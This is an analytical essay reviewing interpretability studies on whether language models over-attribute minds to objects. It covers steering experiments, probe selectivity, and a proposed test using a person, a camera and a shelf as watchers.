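Steering may have led the models to attribute minds to televisions and mountains, or it may have made them more inclined to agree with almost anything. The affirming texts used to derive the consciousness direction tend to contain "yes" and the denying ones "not", so the direction could represent agreement as well as consciousness. In the IDAQ, agreeing always means giving a higher number, since no question asks, for instance, to what extent a car lacks free will.

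The scores give some reason to suspect that steering had a general effect. After steering, the averages for all five kinds of thing were between 6.8 and 7.6 out of 10, regardless of where they had started. Gemma-2-9B's score for humans fell from 7.72 to 6.84, which would be odd if steering had made the model attribute more mind to everything, but makes sense if steering pulled its answers towards 7.

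The same thing happened with a set of questions about the supernatural. The models rated whether 13 things exist, from 0 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely). The table shows five of them, with the last column calculated from the changes the paper reports.

| Item | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Vampires | 0.84 | 2.12 |
| Crystal healing | 1.13 | 2.12 |
| Ghosts | 1.23 | 2.06 |
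| Reiki | 1.52 | 2.15 |
| Hypnotism | 1.82 | 2.11 |

All 13 ended up between 2.05 and 2.16. Vampires would have minds if they existed, but believing in a practice like crystal healing doesn't require attributing a mind to anything. Hypnotism exists, yet the steered models rated it about as likely to be real as vampires. On both questionnaires, steering moved the answers to roughly 70% of the way up the scale. It seems to have given the models a default answer, something like "probably", that overrode most of their information about each thing.

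There is also evidence against this explanation. Kim and colleagues gave the models 95 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They report that steering made the answers express more happiness and optimism. Some of the items are negative, such as "At times I think I am no good at all". A model that had only become more agreeable should agree with these more often too, and so appear less happy. Perhaps steering made the models more positive rather than more agreeable, but that would still be different from attributing minds to cars.

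The IDAQ's companion questions could help settle this. If a steered model also rated a camera as more durable and more lethargic, the change would not be specific to minds. Kim and colleagues don't report giving these questions to the steered models. They also don't report steering with a random direction of the same strength, a control that Zhu and colleagues used in their work on Noor's beliefs. The experiment shows that the consciousness direction affects answers about objects, but not that the direction represents whether an object has a mind.

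The researchers also tested how well the models reasoned about people's minds, using two tests that go beyond the usual false-belief tasks. Weakening the influence of safety training made no significant difference on either. Steering lowered the score on one from 78.6% to 74.3%, which was not significant, and on the other from 40.5% to 33.7%, which was. The main text describes this ability as unaffected by both changes, although a table in the supplement reports the drop. Still, a model that attributes a mind to a car evidently needn't be any better at working out what a person believes.

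### The angle between two directions

Kim and colleagues also compared the base version of Llama-3-8B with the instruction-tuned one. In each version they found a "safety" direction, which separates responses that refuse a harmful request from responses that agree to it. They also found a mind-attribution direction, which separates agreeing that, say, the average robot has consciousness from disagreeing. They then measured the angle θ between the two directions a and b:

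cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

An angle of 90° between the mind-attribution and refusal directions means they are unrelated. At larger angles they partly oppose each other, so moving towards mind attribution also moves away from refusal.

Averaged over the model's 32 layers, the angle between the safety and mind-attribution directions was 100° in the base model and 110° in the tuned one. The angle between the safety and consciousness directions also widened, from 94° to 100°, but the angle between safety and a direction for correct reasoning about other people's minds stayed at 86°. The effect varied by layer. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, which the same team had published in March, reports that the angle between safety and mind attribution widened from 97° to 122° at the last layer. The researchers conclude that the tuned model represents attributing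 a mind to something non-human as if it were a kind of harmful compliance.

Agreement could be a confounder here too. Refusing a request and denying that a robot is conscious both involve words like "can't" and "don't", and tuning might have brought all such responses closer together. The researchers controlled for this well by keeping the same subjects but replacing the mental properties with physical or practical ones, asking for example whether the average robot has durability, or whether speed helps a cheetah survive. This time the angle with the safety direction didn't change significantly. In another control in the March paper, which used unrelated subjects, the two directions moved slightly closer together. So the widening seems to be specific to mental properties.

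The control concerns only the angles. The researchers didn't ask the steered models to distinguish a durable robot from a conscious one, so the control doesn't show that they would.

The change in angle is also hard to connect to the models' answers about objects. The researchers could measure it only in Llama, because they didn't have the base versions of the Gemma models. Yet the tuned Llama rated technology 4.84 and natural entities 5.73, far above people's scores. If tuning taught Llama to treat mind attribution as unsafe, the effect on its answers can't have been very strong. The significance tests also treat the 32 layers as separate measurements, although each layer builds on the one before, so the evidence is probably weaker than the reported values suggest.

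In the March paper, the researchers argue that the lower mind-attribution scores are an unintended result of training against malicious use. They found that only six of the 260 harmful requests they used to derive the safety direction presupposed or encouraged humanlike qualities in an AI. But these requests came from public collections for testing models and don't show what Meta and Google used to train Llama and Gemma. Either company may also have trained its models directly to deny having feelings.

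### An AI-centred bias?

People seem to anthropomorphise partly because they know most about being human and use that knowledge to understand other things. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model might similarly reason from its own position and attribute minds most readily to things that resemble an AI, which they call an AI-centred bias.

They give two pieces of evidence. The models' scores for themselves were close to their scores for chatbots: 2.17 and 2.41 before steering, and 7.04 and 6.95 after. When the researchers weakened safety training or steered the models, the scores for technology and chatbots also rose well above people's, while the scores for animals stayed below people's or rose only a little above them.

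A simpler explanation for the similar scores for "you" and "chatbots" is that these models describe themselves as AI systems, so rating themselves and chatbots the same is consistent. Someone who read the questions as being about one topic would also give matching answers.

The comparison with people is also weaker evidence than it first appears that the bias depends on similarity to an AI. If it did, the model's ratings should have exceeded people's by much less for natural entities, such as oceans and mountains, than for chatbots, which are surely the things most like the model. After steering, the model's ratings exceeded people's by 4.63 points for natural entities and 4.38 for chatbots. With safety training weakened, the differences were 1.97 points for natural entities, 1.82 for chatbots and 1.80 for technology.

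A tendency to give the same high answer to every item would explain the pattern after steering. If the models rate everything at about 7, their ratings will exceed people's most for the things people rate lowest. People rate technology below 2 and animals above 6, so the gap would be about 5 points for technology and no more than about 1 for animals.

The unaltered models showed no such bias on average, and they rated animals above chatbots, as people do. In the March paper's results, their average rating was below people's, although the paper says in its discussion that even the unaltered models over-attribute minds to technology. The July paper makes that claim only about the altered models.

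### Whether the model is talking to a person

A model might also represent minds during a conversation without being asked about them. Metzgar's unpublished 2026 slides, *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI*, describe experiments on this with LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, a 2023 model. She had copies of the model talk to each other in 2,000 short conversations. She told one copy that it believed its partner was a human, such as Gregory, or an AI, such as ChatGPT, but the partner was always another copy of the same model.

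The model asked more questions, used more phrases about mental states and spoke more casually with a partner labeled "a human" than with one labeled "an AI". In all, 17 of 23 measures changed with the label. None changed in a control condition where the instructions gave "a human" or "an AI" as a meaningless code word.

Metzgar then trained a probe at each layer to tell from the activations which kind of partner the model had. The best probe was right 79.5% of the time, compared with 55.0% for the best probe in the code-word condition and 50% for guessing. To test whether the model used this information, she steered it towards "human" or "AI" while it answered 60 new questions, and 13 of 21 measures changed. When she steered it towards "human" and asked how to get a neighbour to be quieter, the model included giggles and blushes throughout its advice.

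This suggests that the model uses a distinction between human and AI partners, but the distinction could be about conversational style. People write differently to friends than to software, and a model could learn this without representing anyone's mind. To try to rule this out, Metzgar wrote 40 prompts about humans and 40 similar ones about AIs for each of ten mental topics, such as emotion, attention and agency. She then compared the direction from each topic's human–AI contrast with the probe's direction.

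One of these pairs is closer to the idea of perspective than anything in the IDAQ. The human prompt is about experiencing the world "from a single, specific point of view", and the AI prompt is about receiving every input through one fixed array of sensors, which could also describe a security camera. The pair's topic covered experience in general, and the direction for that topic matched the probe's direction better than two controls did. One control contrasted a human's cells dividing with an AI's subroutines copying themselves, and the other contrasted round and angular shapes.

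The controls make it less likely that the match comes from the words "human" and "AI" alone. But the directions for all ten mental topics, including social roles and sensing one's own body, passed the same test, so the result doesn't separate point of view from the other differences between people and machines.

### Thirteen minds and no chair

Metzgar also tested whether a model's judgments about minds have the same two dimensions as people's. She gave a base model the comparisons from the 2007 study, with the same 13 characters and 18 capacities, and looked for capacities that grouped together in its answers.

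The model's answers also fell along two dimensions, but both mixed experience with agency. The characters' scores on one dimension correlated with people's scores for experience (0.72) and, less reliably, for agency (0.50). Their scores on the other, which covered capacities such as hunger, rage and joy, correlated with neither.

One way to compare the two maps as a whole is to rotate and stretch the model's map until it fits people's as closely as possible, then measure the remaining mismatch, from 0 for identical maps to 1 for no resemblance. The mismatch was 0.70. Chance would produce a fit this good only about 3 times in 100, so the maps resemble each other somewhat, but not closely. The comparison also covers only 13 characters, and the result might be quite different with another 13.

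The robot Kismet is the only machine among them. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave it 0.13 for experience and 0.22 for agency. The closest character was the man in a persistent vegetative state, with 0.17 for experience and 0.10 for agency. Nobody in either study compared Kismet with a chair, a camera or an ocean.

Adding a chair and a camera would mean 27 more comparisons for each capacity. People would presumably put both near the dead woman, who has almost no experience or agency. The 18 capacities include remembering and planning but not seeing or hearing, so people would have little chance to rate the camera differently from the chair. To find out whether a model treats a camera as having more of a perspective than a chair, a researcher would have to add a question about which is better able to see.

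## Whether the evidence shows a bias

A model that expects guards to notice things, and doesn't expect it of chairs, has learned something true about guards and chairs. The difference only becomes a bias if it goes beyond what the things themselves justify. The claim that language models share people's animacy bias therefore needs four premises:

1. Models treat animate and inanimate things differently.
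2. Something inside the model that concerns minds, and not just classes of words, produces the difference.
3. The treatment departs from what is warranted.
4. It departs in the direction in which people depart.

The evidence gets thinner further down the list.

### Person nouns and common words

The animacy circuits and the surprisal tests suggest that models treat animate and inanimate things differently. The main worry is that the two groups of words also differed in other ways. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, for instance, every animate noun refers to a person, so the circuits might distinguish people from everything else, including animals.

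Word frequency could also be mistaken for animacy. Suppose researchers train a probe on 50 animate and 50 inanimate nouns, and 40 of the animate nouns but only 10 of the inanimate ones are common words. A probe that detected only whether a word is common would label 80 of the 100 nouns correctly.

The circuit study avoids part of this problem because it scores the same two lists of nouns after both verbs. A noun that is common everywhere gets a similar boost after "examined" and "blinded", so comparing the two scores removes most of the boost. The verbs may still differ in frequency, and the researchers recommend controlling better for frequency and plausibility.

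Hanna and colleagues' example of a talking chair better answers the objection that word frequency explains the difference. The models make different predictions after "the chair spoke and began to" than after "the chair began to". Both phrases use the same noun, so the frequency of "chair" can't be the reason. Models seem to treat animate and inanimate things differently when they predict words, but not in every task. The vision-language models in COMFORT did about as badly with a woman's viewpoint as with a sofa's.

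### A mind, or another version of the facts

A model could treat a person and a shelf differently without representing anything specific to minds. The best evidence for this possibility comes from *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), a study of how models keep two versions of a fact apart. In a typical item, a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting. Other items replace the painting with someone's belief, a dream, a film or the past.

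In three models with about three billion parameters each, the researchers found a small set of directions that controlled which colour the model gave as its answer. Directions trained on one kind of context also worked for others. For example, those trained on beliefs could control answers about fiction or the past far better than random directions could. The directions for belief were not especially separate from those for other contexts. The apparent representation of Anna's belief may therefore be a more general tag for "a version of the facts other than the real one", which would also apply to a painting of a cup.

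However, a model also has to work out what Anna believes, and a shared tag doesn't explain how. A companion paper, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, tests this step. In one of its stories, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The model should infer that Carol thinks the cup is blue. Changing which painter Carol saw changed the model's answer in about 99% of cases. When the text directly stated what someone believed, adding a clause about who saw what changed the answer in at most 5% of cases.

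So the models take account of what Carol could see, which they don't need to do for a painting. But a camera pointed at Anna would require the same inference, and Steele and colleagues didn't test one in Carol's place. The models might make this inference only for minds, or for anything that takes in information.

Kim and colleagues ran a control in which tuning changed the angle with the safety direction only for mental properties. This is the best evidence that something in a model is specific to minds, but they used questionnaire statements, so the result may not apply to how a model reads a story about a shelf.

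### Why a probe can succeed when the model ignores what it reads

Much of the evidence about internal states comes from probes, and a probe can score well because it has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed how to check for this. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. A probe can only learn such labels by memorising which word has which. They defined

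selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes perform about equally well on the real task. But the one with 1,000 hidden units could learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when selectivity is low, researchers can't tell whether the probe has relied on irrelevant features.

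An animacy probe could memorise its list of nouns, because each noun, such as "farmer" or "fork", always has the same label. Testing the probe on nouns outside its training set would detect this, but a probe that relies on word frequency would still pass.

Control tasks have limits. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, that they suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to apply them to sentences. Whether a chair has a perspective in a story depends on the story, so random labels for words would be a poor control. Hewitt and Liang's measure, selectivity, can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that scored 74% on random labels was the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

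Even a selective probe may detect information that the model doesn't use. Belinkov describes experiments in which a property was the same in every training example, so it was useless for the model's task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the model's activations.

Steele and colleagues' work on beliefs shows that a probe can detect a distinction at a word where the model doesn't use it to choose an answer. Their probe on the word for a colour could tell perfectly whether the colour was the real one or one that somebody believed in. Yet the directions that controlled the answer at that word had nearly the same effect on questions about reality as on questions about belief. The model chose between the two at the end of the question. When the researchers removed the directions they had found there from OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to zero, while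 removing random directions did almost nothing.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the features that best match a probe for true statements are also the ones that most affect a model's answers. They used a sparse autoencoder to break down the activations of a Gemma model into features. Of the 16 features that best matched the probe's direction, only two were among the 16 that most affected the model's answer. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed between 13% and 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe still changed 6%, compared with 1% for random features. On statements not used for the ranking, the gap was smaller, at 12.2% for features high on both lists and 8.5% for those high only on the probe's.

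How researchers fit a probe also affects whether interventions on its direction work. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), probes fitted by ordinary least squares predicted the target, but intervening on their directions didn't have the intended effect. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, mostly gave directions that worked, provided the researchers chose the size of the penalty by testing interventions. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a probe can score highly even when the property accounts for very little of the variation in the activations.

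Statistical significance is not enough to show a bias either. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports removing directions that predicted whether a model would flip its answer. Removing a direction with a probe score of 0.632, clearly better than chance, had no effect on behaviour, and removing one that scored 0.710 had none either. Only removing the direction that scored 0.778 reduced the flips, by 4.8 percentage points. So a weak but significant probe for "the shelf sees" would be little reason to think that a model treats shelves as seeing.

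### Three standards for what is warranted

Whether a model's treatment of objects is unwarranted depends on the standard.

Judged by the facts, a model is right to deny that a chair has a point of view, because ordinary objects have no mental perspective. The only error would be to attribute one to them. By this standard, Gemma-2-9B's average rating of nearly 0 for minds in technology would be more accurate than the American average of 1.86. But Kim and colleagues point to abundant evidence that many animals have minds, so very low ratings for animals are a mistake. The standard is hardest to apply to robots and chatbots, because people disagree about the facts.

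Using the human average as the standard doesn't require settling which things actually have minds. Kim and colleagues argue that a system meant to share people's values should perhaps share their attitudes about which non-human things have minds, whether or not those attitudes are correct. They also concede that low ratings for things like the ocean are fairly harmless. Compared with the human average, Llama over-attributes minds to technology and both Gemma models under-attribute them, while the average of the three models is almost the same as the human one.

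The human average is a poor standard for testing whether models share a human bias, though. If people over-attribute minds to objects, a model that makes exactly the same mistake matches the average and so counts as unbiased. It would show the human bias only if it over-attributed minds more than people do. The average can show how closely a model resembles people, but showing that they share an error requires another standard.

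A third option is equal treatment given equal evidence. Suppose a guard and a camera both face a gate while a van leaves. If a model infers that the guard could report the van, but not that the camera's recording would show it, the model treats them unequally. We can establish this without deciding whether cameras have minds. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Caviola and others that uses a similar idea. Only one patient, a human or a chimpanzee, could get a life-saving medicine, and the researchers varied each one's cognitive capacity. The models' choices depended more on cognitive capacity than people's did, and the models favoured the chimpanzee when it was more capable. If cognitive capacity is what should count, the models showed less bias than people.

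Deciding when evidence is equal is difficult. "Facing the gate" suggests that a guard sees the gate, but not that a shelf does, because readers already know which of them can see. The standard works best when the text itself provides the relevant information, or when the thing is unfamiliar, like Westra and colleagues' alien.

| What the model does | By the facts | By the human average | By equal treatment |
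|---|---|---|---|
| Denies that a chair has a point of view | Correct | Probably matches people | No bias, unless a story has given the chair one |
| Rates minds in technology at 0.01 | About right | Too low | Can't be judged without matched evidence |
| Rates minds in technology at 4.84 | Too high, if the number is literal | Too high | Can't be judged without matched evidence |
| Expects a singing peanut to be in love | No error, because it is fiction | Matches people | Treats the peanut like a singing man |
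| Tracks what a guard saw but not what a camera recorded | Wrong about the recording | Unknown | Biased against the camera |

No result for ordinary objects is clearly an error under all three standards. Llama's high ratings come closest, but they may reflect how Llama tends to answer rating questions in general rather than how it treats cars.

### Whether models err in the human direction

People over-attribute minds to moving triangles, but the models in Zhang and colleagues' study attributed less intention to the triangles than people did. On the questionnaire, the models' answers were sometimes higher than people's and sometimes lower. Kim and colleagues suggest that the altered models favour things that resemble an AI. If they are right, that would be a bias, but one centred on AI rather than on humans.

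Models do resemble people in the stories about the peanut, and someone could reply that human anthropomorphism also varies with the task. But the stories can't show that models and people share an error, because following a story correctly isn't an error.

Questionnaire habits, such as answering 7 to almost everything, make the direction harder to judge. Researchers could pair every question with its opposite and subtract:

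difference = rating for "has intentions" − rating for "lacks intentions"

The questionnaire can't show that models share people's tendency to see minds in objects until someone checks whether models agree with both a statement and its opposite. Suppose a person rates a car 2 for having intentions and 8 for lacking them, a difference of −6. If a model answers 7 to both, the difference is 0, and its high rating for intentions came only from a habit of agreeing. A model that answers 7 and then 3 has a difference of 4, so it at least leans consistently towards intentions.

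### A test with a person, a camera and a shelf

A more direct test would use one story and change only the thing that might have a perspective. Maria is facing a box and a basket. Ben puts a book in the box and later moves it to the basket. Someone takes Maria into the hall before or after the move. The passage ends "According to Maria, the book is in the". Other versions replace Maria with a small shelf or a camera that is filming.

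In *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting*, models answered a question about a traffic camera that photographs a black car before someone paints the car red. But the question has no matching version in which a police officer sees the car instead.

Freire and colleagues point out that even a verb like "say" can lead readers to treat its subject as an intentional speaker, so the plain version should avoid "watches", "knows" and "thinks". "According to the shelf" is odd, but equally so whether the shelf leaves before or after the move. In the anthropomorphic version, Maria, the camera or the shelf chats with Ben and watches what he does. Three watchers, two times of leaving and two kinds of wording make 12 versions of every story. Half the stories should start with the book in the basket, in case a model tends to answer with one word regardless of the story.

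For each version, the researchers would calculate the log-odds of the first place against the second, as Trott and colleagues did for Sean's book, and then the effect of absence:

effect = log-odds(left before the move) − log-odds(left after the move)

In an invented example, a model gives "box" a probability of 0.8 and "basket" 0.1 if Maria leaves before the move, so the log-odds are 3. If she leaves afterwards, the probabilities are reversed and the log-odds are −3. The effect is the difference, 6. For the camera, the effect might be 4. That would not be an error, because a camera that was elsewhere can't have filmed the move.

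Asking the model where the book really is would show whether it has followed the story and whether the order of the sentences affects its answers. Rivière and colleagues similarly checked whether their models had the facts right. Another ending, "When the book turned up in the basket, the camera was", would help show whether the model attributes a belief to the camera or only tracks what the camera had access to. If "surprised" became more likely when the camera had missed the move, even in plain wording, the model would be treating the camera as having something like an expectation.

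### The probe and the steering check

The researchers would train a belief probe like Zhu and colleagues' on stories about people, then apply it to the camera and the shelf. To control for the word "shelf" itself, they could shuffle the labels "left before" and "left after" among stories about the same watcher. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a similar control, shuffling labels among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning so that position alone couldn't explain a probe's success.

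Testing whether the model represents a shelf as taking in no information requires another probe. The probe should learn to separate people who are awake and cameras that are on from people who are asleep and cameras that are off. Because the same nouns appear in both groups, the probe can't succeed just by recognising the kind of object. If the model does represent the shelf this way, the probe should group it with the sleeping people and the switched-off cameras.

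The steering check would remove each probe's direction from the activations at every mention of the shelf, then measure the effect of absence again. The control would remove random directions instead. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Measurement for the shelf | Represented lack | No representation | Over-attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of absence, plain wording | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
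| Effect of absence, anthropomorphic wording | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Belief probe's accuracy, plain wording (guessing: 50%) | 52% | 50% | 85% |
| Plain stories where the other probe answers "takes nothing in" | 94% | 51% | 9% |
| Effect in plain wording after removing the "takes nothing in" direction | 3.1 | 0.2 | 4.9 |
| Effect in plain wording after removing the belief direction | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
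| Effect in plain wording after removing a random direction | 0.2 | 0.1 | 4.7 |

If the model represents the shelf as lacking a perspective, its answers don't depend on when the shelf left, but they start to once the researchers remove the representation that the shelf takes nothing in. If the model represents nothing about the shelf's perspective, its answers look the same at first, and removing the direction doesn't change them. Over-attribution is visible from the answers alone, because the model treats a silent shelf almost like Maria. The drop from 4.8 to 0.6 would show that it does so using the same direction it uses for people's beliefs.

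That wouldn't quite prove that the model treats the shelf as having a mind, because if Steele and colleagues are right about a shared mechanism, the model may also use the belief direction for paintings and recordings. The evidence would be more convincing if the model also predicted that the shelf would be surprised.

The high numbers for anthropomorphic wording are not a sign of bias, since the story presents the shelf as a watcher. They show that the model can follow a story about a shelf. Without them, the 0.2 for plain wording might only mean that the model could not follow the story. But if the same sentences produced an effect of 6 for Maria and only 2 for the talking shelf, the model would be treating them unequally.

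"No representation" would be the hardest pattern to establish. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes structure that non-linear probes recovered more accurately than linear ones, so a linear probe's failure doesn't prove that no representation exists. Steering could also miss a representation. Perhaps the model represents the shelf as perceiving nothing, but tracks what a thing has seen only when there is some positive sign that it can see. Removing the representation would then not change the model's behavior.

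The model must also be able to pass Maria's version. In Steele and colleagues' tests with Anna, Ben and Carol, models with three billion parameters failed or relied on the order of events, while those with seven billion succeeded. People should read the same stories too. If people's answers also depended slightly on when the silent shelf left the room, finding the same small effect in a model would be the first good evidence that models and people share an error about an ordinary object.
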